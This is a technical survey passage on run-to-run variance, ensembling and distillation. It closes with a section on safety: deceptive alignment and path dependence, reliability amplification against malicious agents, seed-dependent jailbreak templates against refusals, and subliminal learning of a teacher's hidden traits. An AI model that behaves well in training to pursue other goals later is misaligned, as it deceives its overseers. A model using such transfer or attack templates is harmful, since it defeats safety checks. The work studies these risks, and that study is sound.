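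The improvement may come partly from smaller logits as well as from lower correlation between members. $C_{ij}$ is an average product, without subtracting the means or dividing by the spread, so a network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its logits. A version that subtracts the means had far less effect, with a difference between retrains of 6.12% at $\lambda=1$. Smaller logits could also explain the rise in log loss, but Shamir and Coviello did not test this.

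On MNIST, the penalty reduced churn between ensembles of two from 0.64% to 0.37%, with accuracy unchanged at 99.2%. Hidey and colleagues tried anti-distillation in early tests on their parser and found no significant improvement.

Shamir and Coviello argue that codistillation reduces accuracy because the models converge on a compromise between the solutions each would have found alone. Neither Anil and colleagues nor Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw such a reduction, and on all five image datasets the codistilled models were more accurate than single ones. Very large systems may behave differently because their networks have less spare capacity relative to the amount of data. Anti-distillation requires more computation because every ensemble member must run for each prediction. Shamir and Coviello did not distill their ensembles, so it is unknown whether a student would keep the added consistency.

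### Which results measure the whole pipeline

The experiments use different measures, so the table compares each method with a single model on the same task. The parser rows show the number of commands on which the ten runs did not all agree. Both parser methods and the single model they are compared with use label smoothing.

| Study and task | Method | Reduction in disagreement | Change in quality | Were the teachers new each time? |
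|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, advertisements | Codistillation, two models | 35% | Log loss 0.002 lower | Yes |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ImageNet | Codistillation, two models | 25% | Accuracy +0.7 points | Yes |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ImageNet | Distillation, two teachers | 15% | Accuracy −0.2 points | Not stated |
| Hidey and colleagues, TOPv2 | Codistillation, two models | 22% | Accuracy +0.3 points | Not stated |
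| Hidey and colleagues, TOPv2 | Distillation, three teachers | 3% | Accuracy +0.1 points | Not stated |
| Zhao and colleagues, news articles | Distillation, eight teachers | 69% | Accuracy +0.1 points | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, ImageNet update | Distillation, eight teachers | 51% | Accuracy +1.6 points | Yes |

The rows marked "Yes" reflect pipeline variance, because every model that influenced the final one was new. In the news test, this variance covers only fine-tuning, and in the ImageNet update, the architecture also changed. The larger reductions in the last two rows are partly due to using eight teachers instead of two or three, and they are reductions in negative flips only.

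None of these teams ran the nested experiment that would separate the student's own variance from the variance it inherits from its teacher. The fixed-teacher tests from 2026 isolate the student's own variance, but only for benchmark scores.

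## The worst seed

Developers often train a model once and deploy the result, so they risk deploying an unlucky run. A mean over seeds doesn't show this risk. If scores vary smoothly, averaging several models moves the worst run closer to the mean. If some runs fail outright, averaging can help much more, or it can make failure more common.

### How far the worst run falls below the mean

Suppose that the scores of $n$ independent runs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected lowest score is

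$$\mu-e_n\sigma,\qquad e_n=n\int x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. For ten runs, $e_n$ is 1.54. Now replace each run with an average of five models, and assume that the standard deviation of the score falls by a factor of $\sqrt5$. The worst of ten is then only 0.69 of the original standard deviations below the mean. With a mean accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected worst score rises from 76.9% to 78.6%.

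The last column of the table is for students distilled from five teachers. As in the earlier example, the student's own seed adds 0.3 times the variance of a single run.

| Number of runs | Single models | Averages of five | Students of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ below the mean | 0.38σ | 0.60σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.69σ | 1.09σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 0.91σ | 1.44σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.12σ | 1.77σ |

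The calculation leaves out any change in the mean, but ensembles usually raise the average score, which raises the worst run's score too. The factor of $\sqrt5$ is also an assumption, because the $1/K$ law applies to outputs and not to accuracy scores.

Noise from the test set may also explain part of the gap. By the formula, the worst of ten of Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs is 0.23 points below the mean on the test set, but would be 0.05 points below it with unlimited test images.

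### When some runs fail outright

The normal distribution describes results poorly when most runs succeed and a few learn almost nothing. In *GRAIN*, Bui, Yao and Wang (2026) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with ten seeds on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy averaged 76.17% with a standard deviation of 15.44 points. One successful run scored 84.47%, and one failed run scored 52.71%, hardly better than guessing between the two answers.

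From this mean and standard deviation, the formula puts the worst of ten runs at 52.4%, which looks right, but by symmetry it puts the best at 99.9%, far above anything the model achieved. The figures fit much better if three runs failed at 52.71% and the other seven scored about 86%. The mean would then be 76.2% and the standard deviation 15.4 points, with no run near the mean.

Larger models also fail this way. When Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, accuracy ranged from about 10% in failed runs to nearly 70% in successful ones.

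Occasional failures are also hard to rule out. If ten runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because all ten would succeed 5% of the time at that rate.

### From 24 unreliable parsers to one

The most complete test of distillation on a method with frequent failures is *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, from October 2026. Grammar induction means working out how a sentence's words group into phrases without example parse trees. The model merges neighbouring words and phrases in pairs until a single vector represents the sentence, then tries to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. The researchers assumed that merging along grammatical phrases makes a sentence easiest to compress. The model gets no feedback on which tree is right, so different runs can settle on different structures.

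The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 19 words and were two to eight words long. About 63% of them had more than one valid tree, and eight-word sentences had 10.8 valid trees on average. The main measure was validity, the share of held-out sentences for which a model's tree is one the grammar allows. Random trees have a validity of 0.150, and always splitting off the first word gives 0.416.

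The researchers trained 96 models in four pools of 24, changing only the seed. Validity ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, and the pool medians were between 0.24 and 0.55. A typical run was therefore not much better than the trivial rule, and in some pools it was worse. Changing the model size, batch size, learning-rate schedule or compression strength did not remove the variation.

To get one reliable parser from a pool, they used four steps:

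1. Train 24 models with different seeds and let each one parse the training sentences.
2. Measure each model's peer agreement, which is the average share of sentences on which its tree is identical to another model's, and keep the eight models with the highest values.
3. Let the eight models vote on phrases, and build the tree with the largest total number of votes for each sentence.
4. Train a new student on these trees.

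Peer agreement can be calculated without correct trees. It relies on the assumption that models that have found the grammar resemble each other, while those that haven't fail in different ways. The assumption held well here, with a rank correlation between peer agreement and validity of 0.863 across the 96 models and at least 0.838 within each pool.

**Voting on phrases.** Good models often produce different valid trees for the same sentence, so a vote on whole trees can divide their votes among several trees. Suppose five models parse a sentence of five words, a to e.

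| Tree | Models that chose it | Total votes for its phrases |
|---|---|---|
| ((a b) c) (d e) | 1 | 6 |
| (a b) ((c d) e) | 1 | 8 |
| (a b) (c (d e)) | 1 | 7 |
| a ((b (c d)) e) | 2 | 7 |

If the first three trees are valid and the last is not, a vote on whole trees picks the invalid one. Voting on phrases picks the second tree, because three models group a with b and three group c with d. Voting on phrases can also pick a tree that none of the models produced.

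Voting on phrases instead of whole trees raised the average validity of the combined trees from 0.867 to 0.933 across the study's seven pools, and lowered it in none. The largest improvement was in the pool with seeds 52–75, from 0.616 to 0.887. Students trained on the phrase-voted trees were also better, by 0.068 on average.

**Results for the seven pools.** Four pools used the same data with different seeds, and the other three used both different seeds and newly drawn sentences. The consensus columns give the validity of the phrase-voted trees on the training sentences, and the last column gives the student's validity on held-out sentences.

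| Pool | Consensus of all 24 | Consensus of selected 8 | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds 52–75 | 0.630 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Seeds 76–99 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| Seeds 100–123 | 0.969 | 0.867 | 0.839 |
| Seeds 124–147 | 0.981 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| New data 1 | 0.805 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| New data 2 | 0.964 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| New data 3 | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.855 |

The students ranged from 0.839 to 0.994, a far narrower range than the single models'. The comparison slightly favors the students, because there were only seven of them against 96 single-model runs. But seven single models from any of the four pools would include one at or below the pool's median more than 99% of the time, and the highest median was only 0.55. Each student had new teachers, so the range reflects variation from the whole pipeline. Distillation lost little, since no student was more than 0.03 below its consensus.

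Selection mainly helped the weak pools. It raised the lowest consensus among the seven pools from 0.630 to 0.844 (0.843 in the paper's table of pools), but lowered the consensus in four of them. The largest drop was about 0.10, for seeds 100–123. When most models in a pool are good enough for a vote to correct individual mistakes, discarding 16 of them removes useful votes.

Adding randomly chosen models usually improved the consensus. For seeds 76–99, average validity rose from 0.605 with one model to 0.989 with all 24. Adding models in order of peer agreement could worsen the consensus, because each new model was likely to be worse than those already included. For seeds 52–75, validity fell from 0.999 with the two top-ranked models to 0.630 with all 24.

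No consensus beat the best model in its pool. In two pools this was impossible, because one model already had a validity of 1.000 on the training sentences. But identifying the best model requires correct trees, so it is fairer to compare the consensus with the model that peer agreement ranked first. In the four pools that shared their data, the consensus averaged 0.92, with a low of 0.867, and the top-ranked model averaged 0.80, with a low of 0.555.

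The researchers chose to keep eight models after seeing scores based on the correct trees, so that choice was not fully unsupervised. When they instead chose the number on a separate grammar, the average consensus on the four pools that shared their data fell from 0.923 to 0.876, and the worst fell from 0.867 to 0.796. All seven pools used the same small artificial grammar, so the method may work less well on natural language. A valid tree can also differ from the tree that generated the sentence, and the students' trees matched that tree only 49% of the time.

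### Combining different parsers

Shayegh, Cao and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of voting on phrases in *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* and applied it to English newspaper sentences. They combined seven parsers with different designs, running each one five times. They used the F1 score, which measures how well a parser's phrases match those marked by linguists, on a scale of 0 to 100. A parser of this type can reach at most 83.3, because it always splits phrases in two and the linguists did not always do so.

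| Parser or ensemble | Mean F1 | Worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered Neurons | 44.3 | 32.9 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| DIORA | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| ConTest, the best single parser | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| Ensembles of all seven parsers | 70.4 | Not listed |

Shayegh and colleagues also built one ensemble from the worst run of each parser, which scored 69.4, and one from the best run of each, which scored 71.9. The worst runs had an average test score of 50.4 and the best runs 56.8, so the ensembles differed much less than their members did. Even the ensemble of worst runs beat the best single run, which scored 65.9.

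This differs from the grammar-induction study, where no consensus beat its best member. One reason is probably that different designs share fewer errors. When Shayegh and colleagues compared three runs of one parser, each run's trees scored 74 to 75 against another's. Three different parsers scored only 56 to 64 against each other, although all were about equally accurate. Averaging three runs of one parser always beat a single run. Combining three different parsers gave a large further improvement, which a seed ensemble cannot provide.

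Assembling a new tree from parts also worked better here than picking the existing tree that best matched the others, scoring 70.4 compared with 66.3. A student trained on the assembled trees scored 69.7, close to its teacher ensemble's 70.5, and further training on unlabelled text raised it to 71.7. A student trained on all the parsers' separate trees scored only 65.6. Kim and colleagues found the reverse for text, where students learned better from separate members. However, their members shared a design, and text generation does not require settling on one answer. Shayegh and colleagues trained students for only one set of runs, so the results do not show how badly an unlucky student would score.

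### Cheaper remedies for unstable fine-tuning

*Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to make fine-tuning small language models more stable, using 1,000 training examples per task and repeating each experiment with 20 seeds. Of the existing methods, a vote of ten separately trained models worked best, but it took ten times as much training.

Their own method, DENI, starts from a single model. After about 30% of training, it makes several copies, adds random noise to each, trains them briefly and averages their weights back into one model. It repeats this for another 30% of training. Near the end, it makes a final set of noisy copies, which vote on the answer. The noise affects only the newly added layers, so the copies share most of their weights and making a prediction takes little more computation than it would with one model.

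The table shows BERT's mean F1 score, with the standard deviation over seeds in brackets. MRPC is a paraphrase task, and in CoLA the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Task and training method | Single model | Vote of ten | DENI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, all weights | 75.11 (0.66) | 76.54 (0.33) | 77.74 (0.26) |
| MRPC, all weights | 62.73 (1.50) | 65.69 (0.67) | 66.66 (0.61) |
| MRPC, LoRA | 61.70 (6.38) | 66.59 (0.75) | 67.49 (0.55) |
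| Training steps, relative to a single model | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |

When all weights were trained, the vote reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9 on the seven tasks, less than the 3.2 that the square-root rule predicts. With LoRA on MRPC, the factor was 8.5. Occasional failed runs could explain this larger reduction. If two of the 20 single runs scored about 21 points below the rest, that alone would give a standard deviation of 6.4, and a vote of ten would almost always outvote such runs. This explanation is a guess, because Pecher and colleagues report only means and standard deviations for these comparisons.

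Bui and colleagues tried to prevent failures within a single run. They split each minibatch into groups and compared the groups' gradients, the directions in which each group would change the weights. In the failed RTE run, the two groups' gradients were small and pointed in conflicting directions in 43.2% of training steps, compared with 12.4% in the successful run. This conflict could be a symptom of failure as well as a cause, because gradients also cancel once training has settled in a bad solution.

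Their method, GRAIN, replaces the plain average of the group gradients $g_i$ with the weighted average that has the smallest length:

$$\bar g=\sum_i\alpha_i g_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

Suppose the gradients of two groups are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). Their plain average is (1.5, 1), and a small step against it lowers the first group's loss but raises the second's. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give (0, 1) instead, and a small step against that lowers both losses. In general, a small enough step of this kind does not raise any group's loss.

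On RTE, GRAIN raised the mean from 76.17% to 82.59% and reduced the standard deviation from 15.44 to 1.24 points. For Mistral-7B on PubMedQA, the mean rose from 46.05% to 67.60%, and the standard deviation fell from 19.00 to 0.61 points. No GRAIN run failed outright, whereas every other method tested had failed runs on some tasks. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from one run did not reliably help, because all the checkpoints of a failed run can be stuck in the same bad solution.

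Bui and colleagues did not test an ensemble of separately seeded models, so their results do not show which method protects better against a bad run. Their stability theorem compares upper bounds on the difference between runs, and a smaller bound does not guarantee that real runs differ less. But GRAIN takes hardly more computation than ordinary training.

### Choosing a seed or averaging several

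A developer who can train five models could also keep only the one with the best validation score. This takes as much training as an ensemble of five but needs no student, and only one model has to run afterwards. Stopping bad runs early saves some of the training, an approach that Pecher and colleagues credit to Dodge and colleagues (2020). But early scores can be misleading. In the grammar-induction study, validity often peaked early and then declined.

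Choosing a seed requires labelled data on which the relevant failure shows up. A small validation set is enough to detect a run that failed outright. With 100 labelled examples, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 5 points, and the failed RTE run was about 32 points below the successful one. When all runs are about equally good, Jordan's experiments show that picking the run with the best test score gains almost nothing, but an ensemble can still improve accuracy and needs no labels.

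The two approaches differ most when failures are common. Suppose that failed runs all make the same mistakes and that validation data reliably show which runs failed. Picking the best of five runs then fails only if all five runs fail, while a vote fails if at least three do.

| Share of runs that fail | Vote of five fails | Best of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
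| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

Choosing a seed therefore protects against outright failure better than averaging does, provided the developer can measure failure. It does little for consistency, though, because the chosen model keeps the quirks of its training run. Two models chosen from separate sets of seeds would probably disagree about as often as any two successful runs. Averaging usually reduces this churn. A developer with labelled data can combine the approaches by discarding failed runs and distilling the average of the rest.

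Neither approach helps with a failure that the validation data do not reveal. The standard test score, for example, could not have been used to identify which of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models handled swapped subjects and objects best. Peer agreement has a similar weakness, because it favours whatever most runs have in common. If the failed parsers had all learned to split off the first word every time, they would have agreed perfectly, and the selection step would have kept them.

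## Whether safety needs consistency across retraining, and whether ensembling can provide it

Consistency across retraining matters for safety because it lets developers learn about the next model from the last one. It does not make a model safe, since a procedure can produce the same unsafe model every time. Ensembling provides some of this consistency and can make rare, independent faults rarer, but it keeps the faults that most runs share.

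### The case for consistency

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will have a certain fault. If the procedure is perfectly consistent, this means a 10% chance that every run has the fault and a 90% chance that none does. If it is inconsistent, it could mean that 10% of seeds lead to the fault. The developer now tests one run thoroughly and finds nothing. All later runs are then free of the fault too if the procedure is consistent, but with the inconsistent one, the next run still has a 10% chance of having it.

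Faults that appear with few seeds are easy to miss, like occasional failed runs. If 5% of seeds lead to a fault, the developer would need to test 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer later retrains the model ten times, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the new models has the fault.

In the refusal experiment of Chang and colleagues, some prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 attack templates, standard texts for getting past a model's refusals. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in their post-training seed, but in 27% of pairs that differed in their pretraining seed. A developer who fixed the worst attack found on the old model and then retrained with a new pretraining seed would therefore usually face a different worst attack on the new model.

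Two runs can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) used gradients to find the five input features that most influenced each prediction. On a credit-risk dataset, two models that differed only in their seed shared just over one of these five features on average. The paper also proves that two classifiers can give identical labels on every input and still have almost arbitrarily different gradients. Agreement on the inputs a developer has tested therefore does not guarantee agreement on others.

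### Path dependence

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small early differences lead to different final models, because what a network learns first persists and shapes what it learns later. When it is low, all runs produce very similar models, and late training often replaces what the network learned early.

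They illustrate this with two mutually exclusive features. One is associated with corrigibility, meaning that the model accepts correction, and the other with deceptive alignment, meaning that the model behaves well in training only to pursue other goals later. If path dependence is high, a small change in training can decide which feature develops, but a check late in training will reliably show which one did. If path dependence is low, a third feature may appear at the end of training and destroy both, in which case the result of the earlier check no longer applies.

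| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a check midway through training predict the final model? | Usually | Often not |
| Does one run predict another? | Often not | Usually |
| Can an early intervention shape the final model? | Yes | Only a little |
| Will two developers with similar recipes get similar models? | Only if they copy details closely | Usually |

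Inconsistency between runs may therefore make checks during training more reliable. Kwok and colleagues' finding that a perturbation matters much less after the first 0.5% of training is consistent with this. But Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether the two kinds of predictability trade off against each other, and they are mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. Commenters on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggest that path dependence differs between training processes, so developers could choose a process partly for how path-dependent it is.

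Comparing seeds measures only part of path dependence. Nearly all seeds might lead to the same behaviour even though a small deliberate change to training, such as an extra penalty during the first hundred steps, would lead to different behaviour. Reinforcement learning may also be more path-dependent than pretraining on fixed text, because the model's behaviour affects the data it learns from next.

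### The case against, and how the two sides answer each other

People use the model that a developer releases, not the average of all the models the developer might have trained, and the developer can test that model directly. If every release is tested thoroughly, the developer doesn't need to predict one run's results from another's, and variation between runs gives the developer a chance to discard the bad models. Consistency also doesn't guarantee safety. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every seed.

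A defender of consistency can reply that direct tests often miss rare faults. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a fault, a test with 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Ten million prompts from real users would trigger it about 100 times. Real use therefore tests a model on far more prompts than any test before release, but the results are evidence about the next version only if the two models behave alike.

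The same limit on testing can also make consistency a disadvantage, because a consistent procedure may put a fault that no test finds into every release. If a consistent procedure has a 5% chance of producing a fault in all runs, and an inconsistent one produces the fault in 5% of seeds, the expected number of faulty models over 20 releases is one for each. With the consistent procedure, there is a 5% chance that all 20 are faulty, and otherwise none is. The inconsistent procedure has a 64% chance of producing at least one faulty model, but most of its releases will almost certainly be sound.

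If a single faulty release can do irreversible damage, the inconsistent procedure is more dangerous. If developers can notice the damage and go back to an earlier version, the consistent procedure is worse, because there may be no sound earlier version. Both considerations matter less when the final model is tested well.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way to build a reliable decision-maker out of unreliable ones. His wider plan was to make capable AI systems by combining many decisions from weaker ones, which lets errors accumulate. If each of ten decisions has a 1% chance of being bad and a single bad one spoils the result, the result is bad almost 10% of the time.

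In his scheme, three agents come from a distribution in which each is malicious with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise well-intentioned. They discuss the decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and a random draw settles ties. At least two of the three are malicious with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3=3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3,$$

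which is 0.03% when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Exactly one is malicious in about 2.9% of cases, so the scheme works only if the two good agents can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they had to pick one of the three proposals at random, the overall failure rate would be 1% again.

Christiano assumes that no agent is much more capable than the others, since a malicious superintelligence could outwit two well-meaning humans. A seed ensemble easily meets this condition because models that differ only in their seed are about equally capable, but his other conditions are harder to meet.

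**Failures must be rare on every input.** The calculation assumes that whether an agent fails doesn't depend on the question. If most agents fail on a particular question, voting makes failure on that question more common, as in the earlier voting example.

**Failures must be independent.** Suppose that each model fails 1% of the time, but half of these failures come from something all the models share, such as their training data. Voting cannot remove the shared failures, so a three-model majority vote still fails about 0.51% of the time, compared with 0.03% if all failures were independent.

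**Good agents must be able to agree.** In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers cannot agree on any of them, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Multi-step plans create a similar difficulty. Once the group has chosen one agent's first step, the other agents may not know how the plan continues, so the group depends on that agent. Christiano proposes that the agents work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

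### Ensembles that abstain

A selective ensemble, the method of Black and colleagues, gives no answer when its members are too divided. It works as follows:

1. Train $n$ models with different seeds and let each predict a label.
2. Count the votes for the two most common labels.
3. Calculate how probable a split at least this uneven would be if both labels were equally common among all possible seeds.
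4. If that probability is at most $\alpha$, give the most common label. Otherwise abstain.

With $\alpha=5\%$, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2\times(1/2)^5=6.25\%$. The table gives the number of votes needed with two classes and the share of test inputs on which the ensembles abstained.

| Models | Votes needed | Abstention, German Credit | Abstention, six other datasets |
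|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cannot answer | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 2.6% to 5.9% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 1.8% to 4.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 1.4% to 3.6% |

The datasets cover finance, medicine and images of clothing. German Credit has only 800 examples, and models trained on it disagreed far more than models trained on the other datasets.

On any input, a selective ensemble is guaranteed to have at most probability $\alpha$ of giving a label other than the mode prediction, which is the label that the largest share of all possible seeds would give. Two separately trained selective ensembles can give different labels only if at least one differs from the mode prediction, so they do so with probability at most $2\alpha$. If $\beta$ is the abstention rate, the probability of any difference, including one answering while the other abstains, is at most $2(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.05$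 and an abstention rate of 2.4%, this bound is 14.8%.

In the experiments, ensembles did much better than the bound. Black and colleagues built 24 ensembles for each of the five non-image datasets and compared all 276 pairs. No pair gave conflicting answers on any test input, while single models conflicted on 6% to 57% of inputs. The zero conflict rates apparently leave out cases in which only one ensemble answers, since they include the ensembles of five that always abstain. Such cases can be common for disputed inputs. If 90% of seeds give the same label, an ensemble of ten answers 74% of the time, so only one of two such ensembles answers 39% of the time.

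The main drawbacks are that someone has to deal with the unanswered inputs and that all the models have to run for every prediction. The loss of accuracy is smaller than it looks. On German Credit, the selective ensemble of 20 was right on 66.4% of all inputs, and an ordinary ensemble was right on 74.7%. The 8.3-point difference comes entirely from the 16.5% of inputs on which the selective ensemble abstained, so the ordinary ensemble was right on only about half of those, no better than random guessing between two classes.

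The guarantee does not cover correctness, because the mode prediction may be wrong. For McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, it probably would be wrong on many sentences where the models' shortcut fails.

It also holds only while the data stay the same. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, tested what happens when the training data also change, by training small networks on random resamples of nine datasets from chemistry and materials science. Two networks trained on different resamples of the same dataset differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples. Seed ensembles and two other methods that keep the data fixed did not consistently reduce this disagreement, changing it by between −22.3% and +12.5%. Averaging five networks trained on different resamples reduced it by 40% to 54%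 on every dataset. This fits the earlier result that averaging over seeds does not reduce the variance from the dataset.

### What a student loses

Disagreement between ensemble members is a warning, and ordinary distillation discards it. If half the members firmly refuse a request and the other half comply, someone running the ensemble could notice the split and pass the request to a person. A student that faithfully reproduces the ensemble's average behavior complies half the time, without showing that the members disagreed.

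A student that also learns to predict its teachers' disagreement preserves part of the warning that disagreement provides, although Ryabinin and colleagues' student did this less well on unfamiliar images. A developer can also use the disagreement before distillation, by having people label the transfer inputs on which the teachers disagree.

Keeping a second model is another option. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained a model once more and ranked the test examples by how much the two models' predictions differed. Reviewing the top 30% of that ranking caught 58% to 100% of the label changes between retrainings, depending on the dataset, compared with an average of 30% for a random sample of the same size. Ranking by the first model's own uncertainty worked less well on every dataset. The second model requires one more training run and has to run for every prediction, but the developer needs neither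 a large ensemble nor the correct answers. The test covered only label changes, so it does not show that the same ranking finds errors that both models make.

### Erratic and systematic failures

Averaging can only help with failures that vary. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, separates these from systematic failures by splitting a model's error into squared bias and variance. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

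$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning, partly because those questions are harder. But when the researchers split the answers to each question by reasoning length, the longer half was still much more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

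Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, averaging several answers should help, because averaging $K$ answers divides the variance by $K$. For a model with equal squared bias and variance, averaging eight answers cuts the error by 44% and lowers the error-incoherence from 50% to 11%. The remaining failures are mostly systematic, which is the kind that matters if the concern is a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

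Hägele and colleagues sampled from fixed models without retraining any, so their results do not show how much of the error would change with a new seed. A mistake can be systematic in one model and still depend on chance in training, as many refusal failures did in Chang and colleagues' experiment. If we only sampled from one of those models, its systematic failures would count as bias, but part of them would count as variance if we repeated pretraining. Averaging over pretraining runs could reduce that part.

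### When averaging strengthens a shared mistake

Averaging can bring out a mistake more clearly if all members share it. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 leading language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of American primary school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with trained experts' ratings and with how much the teachers' pupils learned over the year, measured by each teacher's estimated effect on test results after adjusting for the pupils' earlier results and circumstances.

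The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the experts' ratings, and the models' ratings were often negatively related to learning. Hardy and Kim tried two kinds of ensemble, one that used unanimous votes and one that gave more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge. Both made the mismatch with learning worse. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error, which suggests that the models shared most of it.

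A simple calculation shows how averaging can have this effect. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a part common to all models, which makes up a share $s$ of the variance, and independent noise. If the common part has a correlation of $r$ with learning, the average of $K$ models has a correlation of

$$r\sqrt{\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/K}}.$$

With $r=-0.2$ and $s=0.5$, the correlation is −0.14 for a single model and −0.19 for an average of 16, because averaging reduces the noise that weakens the measured negative relationship.

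These models differed in much more than their seeds. Members of a seed ensemble have the same training data and design, so they probably share even more errors. The study is weaker evidence about AI safety in general, because estimates of teachers' effects are noisy and describe a whole year's teaching, while the models had only transcripts of lessons.

### Whether one bad member can pass on its traits

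A student might also pick up an unwanted trait from a single member of the ensemble, even if the training text contains no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher prompted to love cats continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers, and the student trains on those. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" more often than it did before training.

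Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

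$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher along $\Delta$, whatever the text is about. With an ensemble of teachers, $\Delta$ is the average of their changes, so a trait found in only one of eight members pushes the student an eighth as hard. The argument does not show whether this weaker push is enough to change the student's behaviour.

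Several experiments suggest that a common starting model matters for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that none of three animal preferences transferred between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher with 97.6% accuracy at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student that started from the same Qwen model became better at counting letters, though it stayed far below its teacher. A student that started from a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

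Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this in finer detail with 160-million-parameter Pythia models from separate pretraining runs. They found that released models meant to have different initial weights shared the same ones, so they pretrained two new models. They trained the students on number sequences, and the table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

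| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared pretrained model, but sharing one makes it much stronger. Many seed ensembles fall into the first row, because the teachers and the student all start from the same pretrained model. Using separate pretraining runs would weaken transfer considerably.

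The protection may not extend to soft targets. Tang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in text the students wrote themselves. Preferences then transferred between separate pretraining runs too, and pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. Much of this was probably direct imitation, since transfer dropped sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the loss. A developer who knew which trait to look for could find signs of it in the ensemble's probabilities before distilling the ensemble.

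Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the prompt and the size of the LoRA matrices, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one test, a student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so it is not only a side effect of LoRA. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at modelling language.

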